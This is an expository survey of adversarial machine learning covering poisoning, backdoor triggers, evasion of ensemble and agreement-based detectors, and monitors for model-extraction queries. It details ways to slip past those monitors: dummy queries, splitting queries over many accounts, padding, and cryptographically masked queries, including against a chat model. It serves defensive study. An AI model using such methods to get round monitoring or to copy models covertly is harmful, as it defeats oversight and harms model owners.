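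Other experiments show how much damage poisoned training data can do. Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, cut the detection rate for chosen malware files from 99.23% to as low as 0%, depending on the amount of poison. The files carried an implanted trigger, a pattern the model had learned to treat as benign. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) plants a similar pattern using only benign files with correct labels.

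### From queries to a retrained recommender

Recommender systems suggest products or films based on what a user has already chosen. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), Yue, He and colleagues attacked such a system, starting with no real data. The attacker submitted a random item, picked the next item from the recommender's list of 100 suggestions, and repeated this to create 5,000 artificial histories. A substitute model trained on the suggestions learned to rank items in a similar order.

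The attacker then used the substitute to create fake users. Their histories alternated between the item to promote and items that the substitute rated as unlikely to accompany it, so that the retrained recommender would suggest the item even in unrelated contexts. In a test on Amazon beauty products, the researchers added 402 fake users, equal to 1% of the real ones, and retrained the target. The promoted items' average prominence in the rankings, measured from 0 to 1 across three types of recommender, rose from 0.066 to 0.240.

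The copies used in that test were rough, sharing only 29% to 43% of their ten highest-ranked items with the target. In the poisoning tests, fake users designed with the target itself worked about as well as those designed with a copy, so Yue and colleagues suggest that a closer copy would not have helped much. The results varied more with the data. For items of middling popularity, the measure rose by 0.11 to 0.28 on the beauty products, but by no more than 0.033 on films and video games.

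*The Dark Side of Explanations* (2023) also copies a recommender before adding fake users, and uses counterfactual explanations to improve the copy. On a set of film ratings, its measure of the attack's success rose from 0.13 to 0.35 as the share of users the attacker controlled rose from 0.5% to 5%.

A recommender does not accept or reject its users, so these attackers had no filter to evade. Yue and colleagues concede that the alternating histories look detectable. They suggest disguising the pattern with noise or more realistic behaviour, but they did not test whether the fake users would survive data cleaning.

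No published experiment appears to have measured every step of an attack on an accept-or-reject classifier, from probing it and building a substitute to getting samples accepted and retraining the filter. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) covers part of this by testing substitute-based attacks on Android malware detectors as their training data grow over the years. The largest gap is what happens between acceptance and retraining. The 89% pass rate at VirusTotal is one estimate of how much poison would get the label the attacker wants, but it is for harmless apps with a few borrowed features. Working malware that had evaded a filter might be much harder to pass off as benign.

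## Why do agreement checks between models fail?

A defender who cannot stop an attacker from finding samples that a model accepts may still recognise those samples by checking them with a second model. Suppose one spam filter classifies messages by their links and another by their wording. The two usually agree on ordinary mail. A spammer who has probed the first filter knows to use few links and gets past it, but the second filter rejects the message because it is still worded like spam. The disagreement alerts the defender before anyone has labelled the message.

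Models trained on different features should generally disagree about a sample that imitates legitimate data in only some of those features. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, tried this on spam blogs, which combine text copied from legitimate sites with advertisements or links. They used one classifier based on a blog's words and another based on its HTML tags, and measured their mutual agreement, the share of inputs to which both give the same label. Trained and tested on 1,400 blogs from 2005, the two agreed 76% of the time. On 1,500 blogs from 2006, agreement fell to 69.5%.

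The researchers used such drops in agreement to decide when to retrain. They checked agreement after every 100 blogs and retrained both classifiers if it had fallen below 95% of its original level, using the ensemble's own answers as labels. This took an average of 1.2 retrainings and brought agreement to 79.5%, while retraining at every check took 14 and brought it to 82.7%. In a second experiment, with five classifiers, the ensemble was right on 93% of the newer blogs without retraining. Retraining only the classifier that had low agreement with the most others raised this to 94.9%.

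However, nobody was probing these classifiers. One collection also came from a blog search engine and the other from a server that receives update notices, so spammers' new tactics may explain only part of the fall. Chinavle and colleagues assumed that a spammer was unlikely to change every kind of feature at once. They acknowledged that two classifiers can agree and both be wrong, which matters more when the ensemble's answers become the next training labels.

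### What the check caught in malicious PDF files

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, applied the idea to single files. Their main test used PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF documents from 202 features of a file's structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Normally, a file that scores above 50% counts as malicious. Smutz and Stavrou added a third answer, "uncertain", for scores between 25% and 75%. If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the agreement is

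A = 2 · |v − 0.5|,

and a file is uncertain when A is below 0.5.

Adding an "uncertain" answer did little harm to PDFrate's performance on ordinary traffic. Among about 100,000 documents from a real network, a version trained on a large private collection put 0.46% of the benign files in the uncertain zone and correctly rejected all 273 malicious ones.

Smutz and Stavrou then tested disguised malicious files from two earlier studies. In the first study, the attacker used a homemade replica of PDFrate to choose decoy items that PDF readers ignore, then added them to the files. In the second, the attacker hid malicious content inside a benign document. The results below are for a version of PDFrate trained on 10,000 publicly available files, with 100 disguised files per attack.

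| Attack | Passed as benign | Uncertain | Rejected as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys; attacker knows the features | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Decoys; features and classifier type | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Decoys; features and training data | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Decoys; features, classifier type and training data | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| JavaScript inserted into a benign file | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Malicious program embedded in a benign file | 77 | 23 | 0 |
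| Malicious PDF embedded in a benign file | 93 | 7 | 0 |

The check worked best against decoys, except when the attacker knew the features, the classifier type and the training data. Smutz and Stavrou tested the privately trained version against decoys from an attacker who knew the features and classifier type. A simple majority vote of the trees would have passed 84 of the 100 files as benign. With the uncertain zone, only 7 passed. Widening the zone to scores between 10% and 90% caught those 7 too, but raised the share of benign files marked uncertain from 0.46% to 1.27%.

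The privately trained version also did better against two of the three embedding attacks, classifying none of the files as benign. But it still let through 81 of the 100 files that contained another PDF. The embedded document was in a compressed part of the file that PDFrate did not open, so every tree received the features of a harmless document, and their agreement was little evidence that the file was safe. Once the embedded document was extracted, both versions rejected it, with scores of 97.6% and 100%.

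Smutz and Stavrou also tested how an ensemble's members must differ for their disagreement to reveal an attack. They built ensembles of 100 support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and attacked them with files designed to cross such a classifier's decision boundary. The ensemble flagged none of these files when each member trained on a random part of the data with all the features. When each member trained on all the data with a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged 99 of 100 files in one attack and 92 in another. With 12.5% of the features, it flagged only 5 and 1. The check therefore needs members that use different features, and a small change in how many features each member gets can make it fail.

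These attacks predate the uncertain zone, so none was designed specifically to make three quarters of the trees vote benign. Smutz and Stavrou say the check cannot detect a malicious file disguised well enough to score like a benign one.

### An attacker with an ensemble of their own

In 2018, Sethi and colleagues designed an attack that uses probing to look for such disguises. It extends the Anchor Points attack, in which the attacker collects accepted inputs and varies them.

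Suppose a filter has two features between 0 and 1 and accepts an input if either exceeds 0.5. Legitimate data have high values in both. An ordinary attacker collects three kinds of accepted inputs: those with only the first feature high, only the second high, or both high. If a monitor uses one model for each feature, its models would disagree on the first two kinds. The attacker can avoid this by training two such models on the filter's outputs and keeping only the inputs that both models accept. These inputs have high values in both features, like the legitimate data.

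With more features, the high-confidence Anchor Points attack works as follows:

1. Probe the target and record its answers, as in the ordinary attack.
2. Train 50 linear models on this record, each with a random half of the features.
3. Discard every sample on which the models do not largely agree. The shares voting for the two classes must differ by at least 0.8, so at least 45 of the 50 models have to vote the same way.
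4. Produce the attack samples from those that remain.

Steps 2 and 3 happen on the attacker's own computer and use no queries.

To measure how visible the attack is, Sethi and colleagues defined adversarial margin density, the share of successful attack samples on which the defender's models disagree. The defender trains a monitoring ensemble E on the original data. A sample x lies in the margin if

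|p_E(legitimate | x) − p_E(malicious | x)| ≤ 0.5,

where p_E is the share of models voting for that class. Since the two shares add up to 1, the left side equals A in Smutz and Stavrou's formula, and the margin is their uncertain zone. With 50 models, a sample falls in it if between 13 and 37 of them vote "malicious". The density is the number of successful attack samples in the margin divided by the number of all successful attack samples.

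The researchers compared the two attacks on five data sets. The target was itself an ensemble of 50 linear models. In the digit tasks, one digit stood for legitimate inputs and the other for malicious ones.

| Data | Evasion, ordinary attack | Evasion, high-confidence attack | Margin density, ordinary attack | Margin density, high-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 10 features | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
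| Mouse movements | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Phishing pages | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The monitor missed almost all of the attack on the first two data sets. On the mouse movements, only one in 500 successful samples fell in the margin, so 100 samples would have an 18% chance of producing at least one flag, if each is flagged independently. The attack is easier to detect on the other three data sets. At a density of 0.16, ten samples would produce at least one flag 83% of the time.

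Whether anyone would notice those flags depends on how often legitimate inputs fall in the margin. Margin density counts only attack samples, and the paper gives no rate for legitimate traffic. If that rate were as low as the 0.46% that Smutz and Stavrou measured on PDF files, a burst of samples with a margin density of 0.16 (16%) would stand out.

The experiment also favoured the attacker. The attacker's filter and the defender's monitor each consisted of 50 linear models, each trained on a random half of the features, and they differed in only one training setting. The attacker could hardly have built a closer match to the monitor without the original training data. Sethi and colleagues did not test a different type of monitor, which might have flagged more samples. Kerckhoffs's principle still justifies the set-up, because a defender should expect the attacker to know the type of monitor.

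In three other tests, the attacker did not need the filtering. When the target was a one-class classifier, the ordinary Anchor Points attack already had a margin density of 0, because the monitor's models rarely disagree on samples inside the classifier's tight boundary.

### Why more models add so little

Models trained on the same data learn many of the same things, so a message that closely resembles the legitimate messages they were trained on will usually pass them all. When the deployed ensemble uses all the informative features, an attacker can also learn from its answers what the monitor relies on, and use them to train an imitation of the monitor.

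An attacker can also probe a combination of models. If the defender rejects every input on which the models disagree, the accepted region is the overlap of the regions that the individual models accept. This overlap defines another classifier, and the attacker can probe its decision boundary in the usual way. If the models are linear, the overlap is convex, so the efficient evasion algorithms for convex regions apply to it. The filter is also stricter, so each accepted sample reveals more about the legitimate data. A silent check, which records the disagreement but does not change the answer, avoids both problems, but the high-confidence attack still works against it because the attacker never needs the monitor's answers.

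He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested combined defences for image classifiers against an attacker who knew every parameter. One defence had a general classifier for the ten handwritten digits and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. It treated an image as suspicious if too few of the classifiers that could recognise a digit voted for it. To make all of them give the same wrong label y*, the attacker searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

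‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*).

The first term measures how far x′ is from the original image x. In the second, J is a penalty that grows when classifier Fⱼ does not favour y*, summed over every classifier that can give that label. The constant c balances the two terms. For every image tested, the search found an altered version that all the relevant classifiers labelled y*. The average distortion (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) was 2.50, which is 81.2% higher than the 1.38 for a single classifier, but the changes were still small.

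He et al. also combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately, and flagged a photograph if any of the three did. They turned the system into a single classifier with an extra class, "flagged", and searched for images that it put in the wrong ordinary class. Combining the detectors raised the distortion needed by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small for a person to see. Images designed to fool only one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time.

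A third defence, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on an image, on a version with fewer colours and on a smoothed version. It flags the image if the answers differ too much. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the images that He and colleagues altered to evade the check gave an average difference of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the unaltered originals. The classifier's answers were therefore more consistent for the altered images than for the originals.

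An attacker with only black-box access would have to run these searches on a substitute, and not every image that fools a substitute fools the target. Fooling any of the three combined defences also took more distortion than fooling an undefended classifier. Feature squeezing nearly tripled the distortion needed on the CIFAR-10 photographs, from 0.214 to 0.601. The experiments still show that a small change can fool all the models at once.

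Training the models to disagree is a more direct approach. In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) trained five networks together to classify clean images correctly while giving different answers to images with added random noise. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble flagged 48.8% of images from an attack that altered them in many small steps and was designed only to cause errors. When the attack was also designed to make the networks agree, detection fell to 27.1%.

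The attacker gained less than this fall suggests, because images that produced agreement were also more likely to get the right label. The share of altered images that were both misclassified and unflagged barely changed, going from 50% to 49%. When an attack altered each image in a single large step, the ensemble flagged more than 99% of the images, even when the attacker aimed for agreement. The check also flagged 39.2% of images with harmless random noise, compared with 4.6% of clean ones.

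### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Separately trained language models often make the same mistakes, even with no attacker involved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time in one collection of 349 models and 60% of the time in another of 71, about double the baselines or higher. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so a defender cannot get independent answers just by choosing better models.

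Some variety does help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. If two models are each wrong on a share p of the questions and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

If two models each get p = 20% of the questions wrong and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of the questions. They would both be wrong on 11.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.47, and on 14.9% if the correlation were 0.68.

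Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. These studies measure ordinary mistakes, and an attacker who searches for shared mistakes should find them more often.

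Newer detectors have had mixed results against attackers who know about them. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) checks for inconsistencies between the layers of one network instead of between networks. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the system had a robust accuracy of 33.7% under an attack aimed at both of its tests. Robust accuracy rose to 80.8% when the threshold was set to flag half of all clean images, but few services could tolerate that many false alarms.

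*USAD* (2026), which uses statistics of a whole batch of inputs instead of a vote among models, kept more of its detection power. Under an attack designed to suppress those statistics, it still detected 81.8% of batches of just ten altered images. Detection became harder as the share of clean images in a batch grew, so an attacker could hide a few altered images among many ordinary ones. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement among new detectors that it generates for each camera frame, so it belongs with defences that vary their answers.

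Reports that an attack has broken a defence can also be wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined an attack that had apparently reduced the accuracy of one such combined defence to nearly zero. These tests usually limit changes to a pixel to 8 on a scale of 255, but the attack code made changes of about 83. When the attack stayed within the limit and still succeeded, the altered images often looked different to people too.

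### Keeping half the features out

If models fail together because they are alike, a defender can try to make them less alike. *Omni* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) searches nearly a trillion combinations of neural network settings, such as layer sizes and training methods. It then combines accurate models whose settings differ greatly from those an attacker would expect. These ensembles did well on five security data sets, but only against attackers who did not adapt to them. The models also learned from the same data, so they may still share mistakes that don't depend on their settings.

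Sethi and colleagues instead tested their proposal to leave informative features out of the deployed model. They trained the target on a random half of the features and kept the other half for monitoring. Attackers can still submit inputs with all the features, but the hidden half doesn't affect the target's answer. The table gives the results under the high-confidence attack.

| Data | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half hidden | Margin density, all features | Margin density, half hidden | Attack samples that fool a model of the hidden features |
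|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 10 features | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.172 | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.075 | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.562 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.648 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.517 | 32% |

Hiding features does not stop the attack, since about 99% of the attack samples still got past the deployed model. But it makes those samples easier to notice afterwards and leaves the owner with features that the attacker has not learned to imitate, which reduces the risk of data nullification. Sethi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal because it is below five percentage points. On digits 1 and 7, however, the error rate rose from 0.5% to 5.1%, which is about ten times as many mistakes on ordinary inputs.

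The last column suggests that directly comparing the deployed model with the model of the hidden features would catch more samples than margin density does. On the mouse movements, nearly every sample fooled the deployed model and 65% fooled the model of the hidden features, so the two disagreed on roughly 35%. Only 7.5% fell in the margin of the monitoring ensemble, whose members each mixed visible and hidden features.

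*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) builds a system on this direct comparison. The system ranks the features by how well each separates the classes and assigns them alternately to two models, so that both get useful ones. With five features, the first, third and fifth go to the prediction model, which answers users, and the second and fourth go to the detection model, whose answers are kept hidden. The owner measures the normal rate of disagreement on the training data. If the rate later rises well above that, the owner gets some inputs labeled, checks whether accuracy has fallen and retrains if it has. The inputs on which the models disagree are also a good place to look for attack samples when attacks are rare.

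### An attacker who knows about the hidden half

Both papers argue that this design respects Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know every feature in the system and the defender conceals only how important some of them are. Their central claim holds for probing. The hidden features never affect the answer, so no number of queries can reveal which of their values are typical of legitimate data. This is a stronger guarantee than requiring the attacker to make more queries.

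However, probing can reveal which features the defender has hidden. An attacker who starts near the boundary and changes one feature at a time will find that some never affect the answer. An attacker who knows about the defence would suspect that the monitor uses these features, especially if they are obviously informative, such as the number of links in an email. The choice of features therefore cannot serve as the secret key.

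Only the range of legitimate values for those features remains secret, and the attacker may be able to learn it elsewhere. A spammer also receives legitimate mail, and the maker of a bot can record their own mouse movements and copy all 26 measurements, including the hidden ones. Such an attacker doesn't need the detection model's outputs, because a close enough copy of a genuine sample should pass both models. Sethi and colleagues did not test this. The figures of 32% to 67% apply to an attacker who knew only what could be learned from the target model's outputs.

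The defence should work better where legitimate examples are private, as with other people's card payments, or where the attacker cannot freely choose the features. For example, a malicious file must still work after the attacker alters it. Smutz and Stavrou also report that connections between PDFrate's features made imitation harder, because changing one feature changed others. Such connections can also help the attacker. If a hidden feature normally rises and falls with a visible one, an attacker who imitates the visible feature may imitate the hidden one by accident.

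The owner also exposes the hidden features by using them to stop attacks. If the owner retrains the deployed model with them, the attacker can learn about them in the next round of probes, and the owner then needs new features to hide. Blocking each sample that the detection model rejects exposes them sooner, because the attacker can learn something about them from every block. The streaming system avoids this by continuing to return only the prediction model's answers, but attack samples keep getting through in the meantime.

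## Can the probing itself be detected?

Agreement checks examine each sample on its own, but an attacker usually sends hundreds or millions of queries before producing a useful sample. The owner can log those queries and run a monitor that searches the log for signs of extraction. Some monitors test whether each query resembles the inputs the model was built for. Others look at how one client's queries relate to each other, and a few compare clients.

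A monitor's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest traffic it flags. When attackers are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged customers are honest. If a service has 100,000 honest customers and ten attackers, a monitor with 99% detection and 1% false alarms will flag about ten attackers and 1,000 honest customers.

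### Queries that resemble nothing real

Tramèr and colleagues drew many of their queries at random from the whole feature space, so their attacker needed no real data. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study*, call this random querying the attack's critical weakness, because a random input is very likely to be an extreme outlier for every class. Suppose a monitor treats an input as an outlier if it is less typical than 99% of the legitimate data. An honest client whose queries are independent would then send ten outliers in a row with probability 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Miller and colleagues therefore expect a monitor to notice even a network of bots that each send only ten queries, though they did not test this.

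The argument does not cover attackers who start from real data. In the staged attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker repeatedly shifts the pixels of a few real digits. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) built a detector for these queries in *When Not to Classify*. They assume that a shifted image looks too unusual for the class the classifier assigns it and too typical of another class.

The detector models what each class normally produces in the classifier's inner layers. For a new image, it takes the assigned class and the most plausible alternative, and compares two sets of probabilities for them. One set, P, comes from the model of normal images and the other, Q, from the classifier. The simplest version of the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

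D = P₁ ln(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ ln(P₂/Q₂).

If the classifier and the model of normal images both give 90% and 10%, the score is zero. If the model of normal images instead gives 20% and 80%, the score is about 1.36. The full detector combines such scores across several layers and across batches of queries. The best version splits each batch into groups of five images and flags the batch if any group scores too high.

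Wang and colleagues tested it only on handwritten digits. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a batch of attack queries scores higher than an ordinary batch, but no detection or false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. As batches grew, the area levelled off at about 0.95 when scores were averaged over the batch, but came closer to a perfect 1 with the groups of five. However, the tests began at the attack's fourth stage, when the substitute's evasive images already fooled the target 80% of the time, and the attacker did not try to avoid the detector.

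### The spacing of queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked for extraction in the spacing of a client's queries. For each new query xᵢ, their monitor uses the distance to the nearest earlier one,

dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over earlier queries j.

Juuti and colleagues expect an honest client's distances to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and their monitor, PRADA, raises an alarm if they don't. The staged attack distorts the curve because each new image is a shifted copy of an old one. In a digit image with 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8. No shifted image is farther than that from its original, so many distances cluster at or below 2.8. They reported that PRADA detected all earlier extraction attacks with no false alarms.

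An attacker can avoid such bunching by using only natural images, as Orekondy and colleagues did in *Knockoff Nets*. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) say in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* that PRADA does not generalise to such attacks. An attacker who needs artificial images can mix in dummy queries, whose only purpose is to make the record look normal. These cost money and take time but don't reduce what the attacker learns from the other queries. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Model-Guardian* that attackers can bypass monitors of query sequences by interrupting the run of malicious queries.

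Kesarwani and colleagues designed a different monitor, which tracks how much information a client has gained from its queries and how much of the feature space those queries cover. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) speculates that an informed attacker could avoid detection by choosing less informative queries from a limited part of the space. Such an attacker would probably need more queries to make an equally good copy.

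### Ordinary photographs

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, a later paper by Buse Atli and the four designers of PRADA, re-examined Knockoff Nets. They copied five image classifiers, using about 100,000 unrelated photographs for each. The copies reached 75% to 97% of their targets' accuracy, which confirmed that the attack works under its original assumptions.

Copying worked less well when the researchers changed those assumptions. A small traffic-sign network without the usual pretraining was 91.5% accurate, but its copy reached only 54.5%. When the target returned only the top label, the accuracy of the copied bird classifier fell from 70.9% to 42.5%. The accuracy of a copy of a larger traffic-sign network fell only from 94.8% to 91.9%. The group's slides list an accuracy of 84.4% for the CIFAR-10 copy made from labels, far above the figure Oliynyk and colleagues list.

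To detect the attack, the group placed a second classifier in front of the target model and trained it to separate images suited to the model's task from unrelated photographs. It correctly identified 99% of both kinds for the eye-disease and traffic-sign models, 96% for the CIFAR-10 model and 93% for the bird model. The model that recognises 256 kinds of everyday objects was much harder to protect, because its images overlap with public photo collections. For that model, the detector flagged only 56% to 59% of the attacker's photographs and wrongly flagged 37% to 39% of legitimate images.

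The same problem arises whenever the attacker can find suitable pictures, as when someone copying a bird classifier downloads photographs of birds. The group found that detection weakens as the attacker's images overlap more with the target's training data, and considers an attacker with plenty of relevant images more realistic. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *MISLEADER* that most defences rely on the attacker's queries being unusual, and that this assumption is increasingly unreliable.

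### Generated images

Yang and colleagues' Model-Guardian is designed to catch attackers who have no real data and query the model with generated images instead. Image generators repeatedly enlarge a small pattern into a full picture, which leaves unnatural traces. To bring these out, the system passes each query through a network trained to tell real images from generated ones and calculates how the network's output would change with each pixel. Three classifiers, each trained on a different kind of generated image, examine the result, and the system flags the query if any of them flags it.

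Yang and colleagues compared the system with PRADA and two other monitors, SEAT and FDINet. SEAT counts pairs of visually similar queries, and FDINet measures how much queries distort the target's internal features. The table gives the range across seven attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Monitor | Detection, batches of 50 | False alarms, batches of 50 | Detection, batches of 500 | False alarms, batches of 500 |
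|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0% | 0% | 13–32% | 34% |
| SEAT | 9.4–13.8% | 0.7–0.9% | 54–81% | 6% |
| FDINet | 86.4–94.1% | 1.6–1.9% | 95–100% | 2% |
| Model-Guardian | 97.3–99.6% | 0.1–0.6% | 98–100% | 0–2% |

PRADA never raised an alarm on batches of 50 queries. On batches of 500, it flagged honest traffic more often than any of the attacks, so an alarm was evidence against an attack. PRADA's original tests had used different attacks, whose queries bunched together.

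Model-Guardian is less accurate on single images than on batches. On average, it detected 94.92% of generated images and flagged 4.12% of real ones. It returns altered probabilities for flagged images. Once a client has sent 50,000 queries, it ends their access if more than half of those queries look malicious.

An attacker could evade those thresholds. At the average rates, a client who sent equal numbers of generated images and real photographs would have about 49.5% of their queries flagged, just below the limit. An attacker could also split 20 million queries among slightly more than 400 accounts and close each one before it reached 50,000. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot resist colluding accounts, though the altered answers would still hinder the attacker.

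The tests covered images from 13 generators, with average detection rates of 98.43% for one family and 97.00% for the other. They did not include an attacker who knew about the detector and trained a generator to fool it. An attacker who uses real photographs leaves no traces of image generation to detect. The detector may also wrongly flag honest customers who upload AI-generated pictures.

### Queries spread over many accounts

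A monitor that checks each account separately may miss an attacker who uses enough accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested monitors on real messages to a chat model. The simulated attacker divided about 1,640 queries a week among 50 accounts, so that each sent as many as a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts separately detected the attack in at most 1% of weeks.

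Khilar's own monitor compares accounts with one another. It summarises the topics of each account's messages, measures how they differ from the previous month's traffic, and looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. In 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns 86–100% of the time, with about 2% false alarms.

Khilar also tested attackers who tried to hide. Padding each account with natural messages cut an early detector's success from 85% to between 21% and 24%. Padding makes an account's shift smaller but doesn't change its direction, so Khilar built a version of the detector that ignores the size of the shift. It caught padded campaigns in 50–96% of the later weeks. Attackers hid better by increasing the traffic slowly while the monitor was learning what was normal, which sharply reduced every detector's success rate.

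A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of honest users. Suppose an honest group with exactly the same pattern of queries appears in a share π of weeks. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability d must also flag this group with probability d, which causes false alarms in at least πd of weeks. If the owner tolerates a false-alarm rate of α, then

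d ≤ α / π.

If α = 1% and such a group appears in one week out of five, no monitor can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time. In Khilar's tests, honest users who ran a standard set of maths questions from several accounts triggered one detector 79–80% of the time, as often as a real campaign did.

Attackers also pay a price for imitating ordinary use. If a share p of ordinary queries would be useful to the attacker anyway, a campaign of n queries can include only about

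√( 2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α) )

more useful ones without detection, provided the monitor knows which accounts to watch. With the measured p of 1.48%, twelve weeks of the simulated campaign would contain about 291 useful queries by chance, and the attacker could add about 51. In practice the monitor doesn't know which accounts to watch, so the attacker has more freedom. When Khilar trained small models on the answers, campaigns that escaped every detector gave at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable one did.

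The successful tests also favoured the monitor, because the attacker controlled 14–50% of the accounts. Khilar found no usable detector when the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, and an attacker with 50 accounts among 100,000 would control only 0.05%.

### What no efficient monitor can detect

A cleverer monitor might find a pattern that these miss, but cryptography gives reasons to think that, for some models, no practical monitor could. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies a learner whose queries and answers are all visible to an observer. The learning is covert if the observer gains nothing useful beyond what some random inputs and their answers would reveal. More precisely, a program given only such random examples must be able to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one.

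Their method depends on the Learning Parity with Noise problem. The target has a secret list of positions in an n-bit string. It answers 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise, but a small share of its answers are wrong. Ozer and Yun (2026), in *Privacy*, explain that the best known method of finding the list from random examples takes about 2^(n/log n) steps. If the attacker can choose the queries, finding the list is easy and takes on the order of n log n queries. The attacker submits a random string, flips one bit and submits it again. If the answers differ, that position is probably on the list, and repeating the test with other strings corrects for the noise.

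A monitor could easily notice pairs of queries that differ by one bit. Canetti and Karchmer's learner therefore masks each query with a combination of earlier random inputs. Suppose the strings have four bits, the secret positions are the first and third, and there is no noise. The learner needs the answer to 1000 to determine whether the first position is one of the secret positions.

1. The learner submits two random strings. The answer to 0110 is 1, and the answer to 1011 is 0.
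2. Adding these strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives the mask 1101.
3. Adding the mask to 1000 gives 0101, which the learner submits. The answer is 0.
4. Adding the three answers by the same rule gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is the answer to 1000.

The monitor never receives 1000. In this small example, it could still find the mask by solving linear equations, so the full method also flips a few random bits. If Learning Parity with Noise is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can then tell the masked queries from random strings. The flips spoil some answers, but for more complex targets the learner can recover the rule by combining many answers.

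Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees whose size grows polynomially with the number of features. This requires the stronger assumption that the parity problem is hard even for some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time. Anand, Caro and colleagues later found methods for quantum data that need no such assumption (*Covert Quantum Learning*, 2025).

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, applies covert learning to query monitors in general. A monitor is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they extract the model. Karchmer proves that, under the stronger parity assumption, no efficient monitor with a basic form of completeness is also sound for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees. A monitor that cannot distinguish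 the attacker's queries from honest ones has to block both or neither. The attack does not depend on how the monitor works, and the attacker can choose every query in advance.

The theorem matters for models that are hard to learn from random examples. If a model is easy to learn that way, the attacker can send ordinary-looking queries without having to disguise them. At the other extreme, Ozer and Yun describe neural networks constructed so that their answers look random to any efficient attacker, which means nobody can copy them efficiently from queries alone.

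How far the result applies in practice depends on what honest queries look like. The masked queries imitate uniformly random strings, but photographs and emails are far from random. A masked query to an image classifier would look like noise. Karchmer also extends the method to inputs whose features vary independently with unequal probabilities, but only for rules that depend on very few features. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that monitors will detect probing, but it doesn't show that every monitor of real traffic will fail.

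### Charging for suspicious queries

A monitor that cannot identify attackers with certainty can still make suspicious clients do more computation for each answer. Dziedzic and colleagues have each client solve a puzzle before receiving an answer, and make the puzzle harder the more the client's queries appear to reveal about the model. The client must find a string of characters that, when added to a given text and put through a scrambling function, produces a result starting with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the client's work, but the server can check the solution in one step.

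To estimate how much a query reveals, the owner trains 50 or 250 models on the original data and has them vote on the answer. The less they agree, the higher the query's score. The system adds up each client's scores and subtracts the total expected for an honest client with the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows as 1.0075^x, where x is this difference, so it doubles each time the difference rises by 93.

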